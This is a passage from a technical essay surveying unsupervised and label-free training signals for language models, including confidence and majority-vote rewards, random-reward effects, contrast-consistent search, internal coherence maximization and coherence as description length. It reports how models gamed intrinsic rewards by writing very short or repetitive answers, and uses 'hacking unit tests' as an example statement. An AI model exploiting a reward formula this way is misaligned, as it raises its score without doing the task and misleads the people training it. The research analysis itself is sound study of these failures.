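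The full proof covers only majority voting. He and colleagues sketch a similar argument for sequence probability and similar rewards, in which a response that is already more probable earns more reward and so becomes more probable still. Self-certainty doesn't fit this sketch, since a response can score well on it without being probable. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove in *No Free Lunch* that training on self-certainty, token entropy or average log-probability reduces the model's entropy. For self-certainty and average log-probability, their proof assumes a simplified model that can adjust the probability of each output separately. Real networks cannot do this, because a change that affects one answer also affects others.

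### Early gains and later collapse

He et al. tested five intrinsic rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small base model from Alibaba. With majority voting, the model at first improved on three sets of competition problems as fast as a copy trained on the correct answers, and sometimes faster. Then its accuracy fell while the majority-vote reward kept rising, because the model increasingly gave the same wrong answer each time it attempted a problem.

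He and colleagues varied the sampling temperature (which controls how random the samples are), the size of each update batch, the KL penalty and the number of samples per question. Nearly every setting ended in decline. The most stable combination they found lasted about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the training problems. With 32 samples per question, the model collapsed within 180 steps, whereas with eight it remained stable for a full pass. A vote over more samples identifies the model's most common answer more reliably, and they think this is why it speeds up convergence on that answer.

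The five rewards failed in different ways because of their formulas. Rewarding sequence probability produced very short answers. Ten tokens at 90% each have a joint probability of 35%, but a hundred such tokens have a joint probability of about 1 in 38,000, so the easiest way to raise the reward is to write less.

Rewarding low token entropy or high average log-probability produced repetition. Both measures are averages over tokens, so a model can improve either score by adding highly predictable tokens. For example, if a model writes a 50-token answer with a probability of 0.80 for each token, then repeats a phrase for 200 more tokens at 0.99 each, the average probability per token rises from 0.80 to about 0.95, although the answer is no better.

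Self-certainty and majority voting declined more slowly and did not collapse within one pass. The majority-voting reward depends only on the final answer, so padding or trimming the text does not raise the reward unless it changes the answer.

He and colleagues also measured how long seven models could train on majority votes before the reward became almost useless. The models lasted between 14 and 195 steps, and those that lasted longest also gained most from ordinary training on correct answers. This fits the explanation that decline begins when a model's most common answers are no longer mostly right, and that models differ in how often those answers are right to begin with. Larger models did not always last longer, since the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 became unstable sooner than the 1.7-billion one.

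### Intuitor and its critics

*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most encouraging result for confidence as a reward. Its method, Intuitor, keeps GRPO but replaces the reward for correct answers with self-certainty. After training on mathematics, Intuitor matched ordinary GRPO on mathematics and did better at writing code. This is hard to explain if a confidence reward only teaches a model to repeat the answers it favours on its training problems.

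Zhang and colleagues suggest that early gains of this kind may come from better formatting rather than better mathematics. When they trained Qwen2.5-3B, another base model, on self-certainty, its score on 500 mathematics problems rose from 52% to 58% in 20 steps. The scoring required the final answer to appear in a box. Before training, 67 responses had the wrong format, and 31 of those contained the right answer. After 20 steps, only three had the wrong format. The number of right answers in any format had gone from 291 to 289, so the whole gain came from formatting. By step 40, that number had dropped to 261.

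They suggest that training first corrects the model's underconfidence and then makes it overconfident. The untrained Qwen3-1.7B often reached the right answer but rechecked it repeatedly and ran out of space before boxing it as its final answer. After training, it used fewer words such as "wait", "but" and "alternatively", which often mark a change of course in its reasoning. One problem asked for the remainder when a long polynomial is divided by x² − 1. The untrained model found the correct answer, −13x + 3, but kept rechecking it until it reached the length limit. After 40 steps of training on token entropy, the model solved the problem cleanly. After 80 steps, it added the terms incorrectly, did not check its work, and boxed −5x + 3.

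This would also explain why models that already follow instructions gained nothing. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's accuracy on the same 500 problems fell from 64% to 50% over 80 steps of training on self-certainty.

However, the decline was less uniform than the summary of *No Free Lunch* suggests. With token entropy as the reward, Qwen3-4B's score on the 500 problems rose from 59% to 79% and was still at that level after 80 steps, but its score on harder competition problems fell from 50% to 31%. A version of Qwen2.5 specialised for mathematics improved throughout training on self-certainty, from 53% to 67%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to its greater mathematical knowledge, which would make its confident answers right more often.

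Intuitor's results on mathematics and the later declines are therefore compatible. A confidence reward can match training on correct answers while the model still has poor formatting to fix or right answers it underuses, and a developer who stops training then will see only the gain. The improvement in coding may have a similar cause, since a model that has learned to finish its answers properly should do better at most tasks. This is a guess, and formatting may not explain all of the improvement.

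### Training on single problems and small sets

To see what sharpening does to individual answers, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 problems for 100 rounds, using average log-probability as the reward. In 22 cases, training made the model more confident without changing whether its answer was right. Two wrong answers became right and one right answer became wrong. In the two cases that improved, the response with the highest reward was usually correct even though the model's default answer was wrong. This is the kind of hidden knowledge that Huang and colleagues describe.

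This is close to what the theorem predicts for a single question, but training on one question can also change the answers to others. He and colleagues chose six problems on which the highest-reward response was mostly wrong and trained a separate copy of the model on each. As expected, training reinforced the wrong answers, but the model's answers to two problems outside the training data went from wrong to right. The same two problems had improved in the single-problem runs, so He and colleagues already knew that sharpening could fix them. The experiment shows that training on wrong answers can improve answers to other problems, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

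Whether training collapsed also depended on the size of the training set. He and colleagues trained on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems, always for 600 steps. Training remained stable with up to 128 problems and collapsed with 512 or more. They repeated the runs three times for the smaller sets, and training never collapsed with 32 problems but always did with 512. Training on 32 problems moved the model about half as far from its starting point, measured by KL divergence, as training on 512. They suggest that with a small set, the model in effect memorises its favoured answers to the few problems without changing how it reasons in general.

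In the most extreme test, the researchers picked 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was wrong. After about 100 training steps, all the majority answers were still wrong, but the model's scores on two sets of competition problems had improved. Based on these results, they recommend intrinsic rewards for test-time training, where the set of questions is small. In one such run on 40 competition problems, accuracy rose and then held steady.

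### When random rewards also work

If a model improves when nearly all its rewards are for wrong answers, correct information in the rewards can't explain the improvement. Replacing the reward with noise is a natural control. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports that Shao and colleagues did this in 2025 and found that Qwen2.5-Math models became substantially more accurate even with random or incorrect rewards.

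*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) describes three versions of this test. The first rewards each response with probability one half, regardless of its content. The second rewards only wrong answers. The third uses majority voting, rewarding responses that match the model's most common answer, but only on problems where that answer is wrong.

Researchers disagree about why such rewards help. *Reasoning or Memorization?* attributes the gains to data contamination, meaning that the model had already seen some test problems in its training text, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* similarly argues that the training activates memorised answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) takes the view that its own training problems were not in the data used for Qwen2.5-Math, and instead attributes the gains to clipping, a standard limit on how far a single update can move the model. It finds that under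 random rewards, clipped updates mainly change the model's entropy. On all of these accounts, the gain depends on the model and the training procedure, and the reward need not carry information about which answers are right.

This makes it harder to interpret the best evidence against the sharpening theorem, which comes from He and colleagues themselves. If training never changed the majority answer to any question, a fully trained model would always give that answer, so it could do no better than the original model's majority vote. On the 30 problems of a 2024 competition, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 51% by majority vote before training and 68% with single answers after test-time reinforcement learning. The 1.5-billion-parameter version went from 37% to 49%.

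The gaps are about five problems and three or four problems out of 30, so the majority answer must have changed from wrong to right on some of them. The assumption of a stable majority therefore fails in practice, probably because learning on one problem affects the others. He and colleagues conclude that the method genuinely improved the models' abilities. But these are Qwen2.5-Math models, the family that also improves with random rewards. Without a random-reward run on the same 30 problems, we can't tell how much of the gain came from the votes.

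### Right answers lost along the way

An average can also hide problems on which models got worse. Lin and colleagues tracked three models on individual problems during test-time reinforcement learning. The models could already solve 44.5% of the problems reliably, and they learned to solve only 0.7% from scratch. On 21.6%, they could find the answer at first but became less accurate.

On hard problems, the right answer usually disappeared early in training. At first, the majority answer often changed from one step to the next, and the right answer still won some of the votes. On the problems that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, eventually got wrong, the right answer won about 58% of the votes at the start and almost none by the last third of training. Once a wrong answer had become the stable majority, the model rarely returned to the right one, as the theorem would predict.

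The damage varied widely between models. On one set of 500 problems, accuracy fell on 54% of the problems for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, 14% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and under 1% for Qwen3-4B, which had reliably solved three quarters of them from the start.

The figures for Llama are inconsistent. Lin and colleagues report the share of problems that got worse as 54% in one place and above 60% in another. They also report that accuracy on these problems fell by an average of 63 percentage points, which should have lowered the model's overall accuracy by about 34 points, but overall accuracy rose from 44% to 52%. The two measurements may come from different sampling conditions, but it is hard to tell from them how large the damage was. The finding that right answers win early votes and then vanish has better support, since it fits both the theorem and the single-problem experiments.

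Lin and colleagues reduced the damage without labels by giving less weight to votes whose outcome kept changing and small rewards to popular minority answers. This delays the loss of a right answer that has some support, but it cannot identify which of the competing answers is right.

### What confidence measures

Confidence and agreement measure which answers a model already tends to give. This is often useful in mathematics, because a model trained on a lot of correct mathematics tends towards right answers more often than not. The rewards work the same way on any subject where the model has such a tendency, including when it gives moral verdicts or refuses to help.

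Suppose a model trained on human text is asked whether it is acceptable to tell a white lie about a present, and says yes in 55% of its responses. With β = 1, three optimal updates under majority voting would raise that to 77%, 90% and then 96%. The model would have learned nothing new about white lies, and its responses would no longer show the original split, which may have reflected a real division of opinion among the people who wrote the text. A sharpened model gives the more common view as if it were settled. If Anthropic wanted a model that refuses to tell white lies, this training would increase the reward while moving the model away from what the company wanted.

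The danger is easier to miss with values than with mathematics. He et al. could tell that their model was getting worse only because they had correct answers to compare with its own. The reward rose steadily through both the improvement and the collapse. A developer who trained a model on its own moral confidence would see the same steady rise, but would have no answer key to check the model against.

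## Logical consistency and coherence across many answers

Confidence and agreement are measured one question at a time, so a model that keeps repeating the same wrong answer can get the highest score on both. Comparing answers to different questions catches some of these mistakes. If a model says that the Danube is longer than the Rhine, the Rhine is longer than the Volga, and the Volga is longer than the Danube, we can tell that at least one answer is wrong without knowing the length of any of the rivers.

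### What consistency can check by itself

Probabilities can contradict each other too. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance that a share price will rise this month and a 60% chance that it won't. Someone could sell the model a bet on each outcome for 60 cents, with the winning bet paying $1. The seller collects $1.20 and pays out $1 whatever happens. Such a guaranteed profit is called a Dutch book, and the statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that forecasts allow one exactly when they break the laws of probability.

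Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked language models for forecasts about events constructed from stock returns, then computed the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee. The forecasts were substantially incoherent, especially when the events had richer logical relationships, and irrelevant details in the prompt could make the incoherence ten times worse.

A forecast can pass this test and still be useless. A model that gives a 99% chance of snow in the Sahara tomorrow and a 1% chance of no snow allows no Dutch book. A bettor could expect to make money from it only by using outside information, such as knowledge of the climate. Checking for logical consistency can reveal that a set of answers contains an error, but many sets that contain errors are consistent.

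### Contrast-consistent search

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) hoped to use consistency to find a model's internal representation of truth, beyond using it to test for mistakes. A model may write something false, perhaps because it is imitating a common misconception, while its internal states still represent the truth. They reasoned that a representation of truth must obey logic and that few other things inside a model would, so searching for something that does might find that representation.

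Contrast-consistent search (CCS) takes a yes-or-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", and turns it into a contrast pair, one text that answers "Yes" and one that answers "No". As the model reads each text, every layer of the network produces a long list of numbers called activations, and CCS records those of one layer. To remove the most obvious difference within a pair, the last word, CCS subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from those of each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts.

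It then trains a probe, a small classifier that takes the activations as input. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability that the text is true. Training changes only these weights, not the language model's.

With p⁺ for the probability that the "Yes" text is true and p⁻ for the "No" text, the probe's training minimises the sum of two terms:

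consistency loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²

confidence loss = min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe could achieve that by always giving 0.5, so the confidence loss penalizes this. If the probe gives 0.5 to both texts, the consistency loss is 0 and the confidence loss is 0.25. If it gives 0.9 to both, the losses are 0.64 and 0.81. If it gives 0.9 to one and 0.1 to the other, they are 0 and 0.01, by far the lowest total of the three.

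That last total is the same whichever text gets the 0.9. A probe that marks every falsehood as true therefore has the same loss as its mirror image, so training cannot settle which direction means "true". Burns and colleagues scored both versions against the correct answers and reported the higher accuracy. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) also used the correct labels to choose the direction of their unsupervised probes.

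In an appendix, Burns and colleagues suggest a way to fix the polarity without labels. If the probe puts two statements in opposite groups, one must be true and the other false. Joining them with "and" makes a false statement, so the group that contains the joint statement is the false one. This works in principle because "and" treats true and false differently, and would behave like "or" if the two were swapped everywhere. The information that fixes the polarity comes from the meaning of "and", which the model learned from human text and the researcher relies on.

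CCS did moderately well, with an average accuracy of 71.2% across five models and ten sets of questions. Asking the model directly and correcting for any bias towards one answer reached 67.2%, and a probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also put a series of absurd answers before the questions, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. For one model, UnifiedQA, this reduced the accuracy of direct answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. Correct answers placed before the questions had a similar effect, so the prefix may simply have been unlike the text the model was trained on. The result therefore doesn't necessarily show that the model still represented the truth while giving worse answers.

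### Why any feature fits the same loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the two losses do not favour truth. For any rule h that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, such as whether the question contains an even number of letters, a probe can output p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The consistency loss is then [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0. One of the two probabilities is always 0, so the confidence loss is 0 as well. The probe in this example therefore has the lowest possible loss, even though its answers depend only on whether the number of letters is even.

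A second theorem applies to any existing probe. If someone replaces both of the probe's probabilities with one minus their values, on any questions they choose, the total loss stays the same, provided a small correction has made the confidence loss symmetrical. Someone could therefore turn a probe for truth into a probe for anything else, one question at a time, without changing the loss.

This is much worse than an unsettled polarity. For 1,000 questions there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sets of answers, and all of them have the same losses. Picking out the right set takes 1,000 bits, and settling the polarity provides only one of them.

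The theorems establish which probes could exist, but training may never find most of them. A linear probe can't detect a feature unless the network represents it in a suitable form, and few networks are likely to track whether the number of letters is even. What CCS finds therefore depends on which features are prominent in the activations, and it finds truth only if truth is among them.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this with film reviews and Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. Normally the probes learned whether a review was positive or negative. The researchers then added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, and accuracy on the reviews fell to chance level, 50%. Two standard clustering methods and many of the CCS probes now separated the prompts by the added word. The CCS probes differed from one another only in their random starting weights.

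Real film reviews are unlikely to end with "Shed", so another version used the opinion of a character called Alice. The prompt described her as an expert whose answers everyone copies. It also gave her opinion of each review, and the researchers chose these opinions at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues interpret this cautiously, since a probe could get the same result by detecting whether the word "positive" or "negative" in the proposed answer matched the one in Alice's opinion.

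Even with that caution, the Alice example is a bigger problem for the method than the bananas example. A model can predict human text more easily if it can represent what different people believe, and a person's beliefs are mostly logically consistent too. Someone who thinks the moon landings were faked, for example, will deny that they were real. Farquhar and colleagues expect this problem to affect methods after CCS as well, because a method with stricter consistency rules could still find a simulated character's beliefs. Adding a rule for "and" would not help either, since Alice presumably also thinks that joining a true statement to a false one makes a false statement.

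Later work suggests that the consistency term contributed little even when CCS succeeded. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) took five datasets on which CCS reached accuracies of 87% to 100% and removed one term at a time. Accuracy was still 81% to 100% with only the confidence term, but fell to between 60% and 70% with only the consistency term.

They found that the confidence term pushes the probe towards the directions in which the activations vary most. Truth is often one of these directions because the two texts in a contrast pair are almost identical apart from which one is true. On this account, much of CCS's success came from people designing pairs in which truth was salient, meaning that it stood out without anyone specifying which feature mattered.

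### Internal coherence maximization

If consistency alone cannot separate most sets of answers, a method needs another way to rank the consistent ones. Internal coherence maximization (ICM), developed by Wen and colleagues, ranks them by how well a pretrained model can predict each label from all the others. It uses the model's output probabilities, not its activations.

Let D be a set of examples x₁, x₂, … with labels y₁, y₂, …. To score the label y₁, ICM puts the other examples and their labels into a prompt, adds x₁ without its label, and records the probability that the model gives to y₁. It does this for every example and adds up the logarithms:

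P(D) = Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples)

Wen and colleagues call this sum mutual predictability. If a model assigns probability 0.9 to each of 2,000 labels, the sum is about −211. If it can do no better than 0.5, as with random labels, the sum is about −1,386.

Mutual predictability has an obvious loophole, because a set in which every label is "true" is extremely easy to predict. ICM closes it with I(D), a count of the contradictions between labels under the rules of the task. The full score is

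U(D) = αP(D) − I(D)

where α sets the balance between the two terms. Wen and colleagues started with α at 50 and sometimes reduced it to 20 or 30 to speed up the search. At 50, the penalty is surprisingly light. The formula counts each contradictory pair twice, once in each order, so a contradiction costs two points. Lowering the probability of a single label from 50% to 48% costs about the same. This may be why Wen and colleagues found that maximising U still left many contradictions, and why they added a separate step to remove them.

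Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM builds up a good set gradually:

1. It gives random labels to a few examples, usually eight.
2. It picks another example, which may already have a label, and assigns the label that the model finds most probable given the rest. Examples with a logical connection to ones already labelled are up to 100 times more likely to come up.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, it tries the consistent ways of labelling the two examples and keeps the one with the highest score.
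4. If the total score has gone up, it accepts the change. If the score has fallen by d points, it accepts the change with probability e^(−d/T), where T is a "temperature" that falls as the search goes on.

Accepting some bad changes keeps the search from getting stuck early. With the published settings, a change that lowers the score by five points has a 61% chance of being accepted at the first step and about a 2% chance at the thousandth. ICM took two to four steps per example on average. Wen and colleagues then trained the model on the finished labels.

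### Lying and hacking tests

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four statements:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

(Unit tests are small programs that check whether code works. Hacking them means making them pass without doing the job.)

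There are sixteen ways to mark four statements true or false. Logic requires exactly one of statements 1 and 2 to be true, and exactly one of 3 and 4, which leaves four ways. These form two pairs, and the markings in each pair give opposite answers for every statement. Logic alone doesn't determine which of the four is correct.

Some invented numbers show how the model's prior can do this. Suppose that, before seeing any labels, a model gives a probability of 0.6 to statements 2 and 4 both being true, 0.2 to both being false, and 0.1 to each of the mixed cases. If statement 4 is true, the model's probability for statement 2 is 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86. To keep the arithmetic short, the table below scores only statements 2 and 4, each predicted from the other.

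| Statements marked true | Contradictions | Mutual predictability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 4 (honesty, correct code) | 0 | −0.31 |
| 1 and 3 (lying, hacking) | 0 | −0.81 |
| 2 and 3 (honesty, hacking) | 0 | −3.04 |
| 1 and 4 (lying, correct code) | 0 | −3.04 |

The mixed labellings score badly because the model associates honesty with correct code, and lying with hacking. That association favours the top row and its mirror image, the second row, equally. If the model had given a probability of 0.4 to both statements being true and 0.4 to both being false, the two rows would have tied at −0.45. The top row scores higher only because the model is already inclined to call honesty harmless, as most people who wrote its training text would.

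This advantage could shrink with more examples. After reading several hundred labels that are all reversed, a model that is good at picking up patterns will predict the next reversed label almost as confidently as it would have predicted a correct one. The correct set of labels and the reversed set would then have nearly equal scores.

Qiu and colleagues, whose measure of coherence amounts to description length, avoid this by predicting the labels one after another, starting with no labels given. The earliest predictions then have no reversed examples to follow, so the model's initial preference counts in full. In the example above, their measure favours the top row over its mirror image by three to one, compared with only about 1.65 to one for mutual predictability.

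ICM may get the same benefit from its search, because most of the early labels depend on the model's own idea of "harmless". In an experiment that fits this explanation, Wen and colleagues started the search with labels that were all wrong, on questions about common misconceptions. Accuracy fell only moderately, because the search could correct its early labels.

### Results on three benchmarks

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on school math problems (GSM8K), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and paired replies to user requests (Alpaca). The table gives the test accuracy of models trained on labels from different sources, and of a CCS probe for comparison.

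| | Labels supplied with the data | ICM labels | GPT-4o labels | CCS probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.1% (correct) | 77.0% | 75.1% | 67.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0% (correct) | 90.9% | 81.9% | 63.0% |
| Alpaca | 65.5% (human) | 68.0% | 65.2% | 53.0% |

ICM came within about a point of training on correct labels for mathematics and misconceptions, and did 2.5 points better than training on human labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. It beat CCS by at least ten points on every task, even though CCS used the best layer and the right polarity, both chosen using the correct answers.

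The Alpaca result matters most for values, but it is easy to read too much into. One person labelled each training pair, while the test's reference answers were the majority vote of four people. The model trained with ICM therefore agreed with a panel of people slightly more often than the model trained on individual judgements. This is an advantage over cheap labelling, but the score still measures agreement with people. If ICM had found a better standard of harmlessness than the panel's, its accuracy would have fallen.

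The TruthfulQA result has a more serious problem. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues re-examined ICM in January 2026 and report that its consistency rule for this dataset used the correct labels. The rule required two answers to the same question to receive the same label if their correct labels matched and opposite labels if they didn't, instead of forbidding two different answers from both being true.

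One TruthfulQA question asks for the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host the national government. The dataset labels London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg as wrong answers, so the rule required the model to mark all four true or all four false. A model that was sure London was wrong would then get Saint Petersburg right without knowing anything about it.

For a question with ten possible answers, such a rule reduces the number of possible labellings from 1,024 to two. Wen and colleagues deleted the labels from their data file to prevent a leak, but the search still got information through the rule. The 90.9% therefore can't be credited entirely to an intrinsic signal. The leak probably doesn't account for most of it, though, since accuracy fell only moderately when Wen and colleagues switched the rule off.

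### Which parts do the work

On Alpaca, by contrast, the search almost always ended with the same label on every example when the consistency rule was switched off. The rule does not determine which answers are better, but without it the labels that were easiest to predict were useless.

Wen and colleagues also tested whether the models would have learned as well from any equally accurate labels. They added random errors to correct labels until the accuracy matched that of the ICM labels. Models given these labels as examples in the prompt did substantially worse than models given the ICM labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that the ICM labels fit the model's own understanding of the task better. If so, the errors in the ICM labels would also tend to make sense to the model, which would make them harder to notice than random errors.

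Shrivastava and colleagues tested whether the elaborate search was necessary by trying several much simpler methods on the same datasets. For each method, they measured how much of the gap it closed between an untrained model and a model given correct labels. If the untrained model scores 50% and correct labels bring it to 80%, a method that closes 90% of the gap scores 77%.

The simplest method puts a few examples with random labels into the prompt. This closed between 53% and 93% of the gap, depending on the dataset. On Alpaca, a single example with a random label brought the model within one percentage point of its accuracy with correctly labelled examples. A random label can't teach the model which reply is better, so the example presumably showed it only the task and the answer format, and the model chose between replies using its existing idea of "helpful and harmless".

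A slightly longer method combines bootstrapping with consistency. The model labels some examples, then the researchers resolve contradictions in favour of the more confident answer and put the labels in the prompt for the next round. Two rounds closed 83% to 100% of the gap. When Shrivastava and colleagues further trained (fine-tuned) the model on the same labels, they closed 91% to 99%. So simple methods reproduce nearly all of the reported gain.

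Coherence may still matter despite these results. Each round of bootstrapping chooses labels that are likely under the model given the previous ones, so it tends to raise mutual predictability without computing it. Qiu and colleagues prove that a simple form of bootstrapping approximates coherence optimisation. But the results make ICM's specific score and search look unnecessary. In the discussion under Wen and colleagues' announcement, a researcher who had been replicating the method attributed most of its success to logical consistency and to words such as "truthfulness" and "helpfulness" in the prompts.

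Shrivastava and colleagues also found reasons to be careful with the published numbers. When they ran the official code on Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had finished 256 examples. A developer with no correct labels would not have known to stop at 75%. Shrivastava and colleagues had confirmed the settings with Wen and colleagues, and other researchers reported similar problems to them.

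The original prompts also ended with a stray space, which lowered the scores of the untrained models. In these models' training text, a space on its own usually comes before a number, so a model given "The capital of France is" followed by a space may continue with a distance in kilometres. Part of the improvement over the untrained models was therefore due to the stray space.

Finally, label-free methods nearly matched correct labels only when the training set was small, at about 2,000 examples. With about 30,000, correct labels raised accuracy by a further ten points or so, while the label-free methods gained less, gained nothing or collapsed to near chance. Shrivastava and colleagues think that a large training run teaches the model new things, while a small one mostly elicits what it already has. They did not run ICM at this size, but the information argument suggests that it would face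 the same limit.

### An assistant trained without human labels

Wen and colleagues went beyond choosing between two replies and trained two assistants by reinforcement learning. For the first, they had the base version of Claude 4 Sonnet label their 5,000 comparisons for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, then trained a reward model on those labels. For the second, they trained the reward model on the high-quality human labels that Anthropic uses for its products.

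The prompts were too long for the original ICM search, so the researchers used a different version. The model first labels all the data. The procedure then splits the data into parts, trains a copy of the model on all but one, and uses that copy to relabel the part left out. It resolves contradictions in favour of the most confident label and repeats the cycle. This is very close to the bootstrapping that Shrivastava and colleagues found sufficient, so their doubts about the original search do not apply to this experiment.

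The two assistants scored about the same on average. The one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and coding. Its chat scores rose about two and a half times as fast during training.

The judge was another reward model, from the production training of Claude 4 Opus. That training presumably drew on a great deal of human judgement, so the experiment removed human labels from the assistant's training but still relied on human judgement indirectly to assess it. The result shows that a model can use one sentence and its own prior to learn much of what Anthropic's usual process rewards. It doesn't show that the assistant was safe in ways the judge would have missed. If the base model and the judge had both learned from similar text to prefer, say, a cautious tone, both would have counted that tone as safety.

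A direct test of the reward models was less favourable to ICM. On a standard benchmark of paired replies, the Sonnet reward model trained on 5,000 ICM labels was right 79% of the time on average, and the one trained on 5,000 human labels did better. The difference was clearest on two hard sections, one on chat and one on mathematics, where the human-trained model reached 66% and most of the others were close to chance. But when there were only 512 human labels, ICM beat them by 6% for Sonnet and by 15% for the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku.

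The advantage of training without human labels seems to depend on how many good labels a developer can afford and how well the model can use them. Wen and colleagues initially reported in 2025 that an assistant based on Haiku and trained without human labels outperformed its human-supervised counterpart. In the revised experiment, which used a stronger model and production labels, the two tied.

### A private taste in poems

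ICM can only bring out ideas that are salient to the model, and Wen and colleagues designed a test to show this. They imagined a reader who loves poems about the sun. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems, then filtered them so that exactly one poem in each pair contained the word "sun". The imagined reader would always prefer that poem. They told Llama 70B only to judge which poem was better.

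The resulting labels matched the reader's taste no better than chance. The model could certainly identify which poems mentioned the sun, and labeling them by that rule would have been consistent and predictable. But so would preferring the poem with more regular rhymes, the sadder poem, or the one without the sun, and nothing in the prompt or the prior indicated which rule this reader used. If the researchers had written "mentions the sun" in the task sentence, ICM would very likely have found the right labels.

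Many values that matter more to people than their taste in poems are just as private. What one family considers respectful, or how much risk a patient is willing to take, may differ from anything that a model trained on everybody's writing associates with the word "better". The same is true of a moral view that most of that writing rejects. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei) applies ICM to moral judgements, where people agree far more on what the words in the task sentence mean than they do for poems about the sun.

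Developers should worry more about cases where something favors a wrong answer than about cases like the poem test, where nothing favored the right one. Shrivastava and colleagues warn that simple label-free methods may fail when a human belief is salient and consistent but false, and Canavan and colleagues found that none of the methods they tried worked reliably when something other than truth was more salient. A set of labels that reflects what people tend to believe can be as coherent as one that reflects the truth, and may well be easier for the model to predict.

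## Compression and the choice of prior

How easily a model can predict a set of answers depends on its prior, and the theory of data compression makes this dependence exact.

### Why good predictions give short descriptions

Suppose a weather station records whether it rained on each of 1,000 days. Writing 1 for rain and 0 for no rain takes 1,000 bits. If the station is in a desert where it rains on one day in a hundred, the staff can shorten the record by giving dry days a short code and wet days a long one. The ideal code for an event with probability p has log₂(1/p) bits, which is 0.0145 bits for a dry day and 6.64 bits for a wet one. Nobody can write a fraction of a bit, but arithmetic coding turns the whole record into a single number, so the rounding happens only once. With 990 dry days and 10 wet ones, the record takes 81 bits.

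If the staff used the desert code in a city where it rains every other day, 1,000 days would take about 3,330 bits, more than three times as many as recording each day as a one or a zero. The length of a description depends on the probabilities behind the code, and those probabilities are the prior.

In *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber applies the same reasoning to physics. A law that predicts events well lets us encode them in fewer bits. General relativity shortened the description further than Newton's theory had, because it explained many observations that deviated from Newton's predictions. The total must also include the bits needed to state the law, since otherwise the best law would be a list of everything that ever happened.

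### Coherence measured in bits

Qiu and colleagues apply this to a model's answers. If a₁, …, aₙ are the answers to n questions, their coherence is

χ = log₂ P(a₁) + log₂ P(a₂ | a₁) + … + log₂ P(aₙ | a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)

Each term is the log-probability of one answer given the answers before it, so the sum is the log of the joint probability of all the answers. −χ is therefore the number of bits needed to encode the answers under the model's prior, and maximising coherence minimises this description length. In theory the order of the questions does not matter, but this holds only approximately for real language models.

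Their example concerns sauces. A model has a prior over what someone puts on burgers and what they dip French fries in:

| | Burger: mayonnaise | Burger: mustard | Burger: other |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fries: mayonnaise** | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| **Fries: ketchup** | 0 | 0.175 | 0.175 |
| **Fries: other** | 0 | 0.175 | 0.175 |

Mayonnaise is the least likely answer to each question on its own, with a probability of 0.3 against 0.35 for each alternative. But mayonnaise for both has a joint probability of 0.3, so its coherence is log₂ 0.3, or −1.74. Mustard with ketchup has a joint probability of 0.175 and a coherence of −2.51. Mayonnaise for both is therefore the most coherent pair of answers, and it takes 1.74 bits to describe instead of 2.51.

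This is how coherence can find an answer that confidence in single answers would miss. But it can also favor a minority view. If the table described a population, 70% of people would never eat mayonnaise, and the most coherent answer would still be mayonnaise, because the people who like it all agree with each other and the rest are split four ways. The same could happen with moral questions, where a small movement with a uniform doctrine may be easier to describe than a majority whose members combine their views in many different ways.

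To find coherent answers, Qiu and colleagues use Gibbs sampling, which repeatedly picks a question and samples a new answer to it given the current answers to the others. A setting called β controls how strongly the search favours coherence. In the sauce example, the search would ideally return mayonnaise 30% of the time with β at 1, 79% with β at 5 and 98% with β at 10. Raising β is another form of sharpening, applied to whole sets of answers. In practice, the search may get stuck. If it starts from mustard and ketchup, it cannot reach mayonnaise by changing one sauce at a time unless the zeros in the table are actually small positive numbers, and even then it may take a long time.

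In one experiment, a minority style took over. Qiu and colleagues ran 2,048 rounds of Gibbs sampling with Claude 3.5 Haiku on twelve scientific questions and four emotional ones, such as a message from someone who had just lost their job. The scientific answers drifted towards the style of the emotional ones, until an answer about photosynthesis included the phrase "A sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". The researchers say they picked the setup where the effect was clearest, and that two other setups showed it less consistently.

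### What the optimality theorem covers

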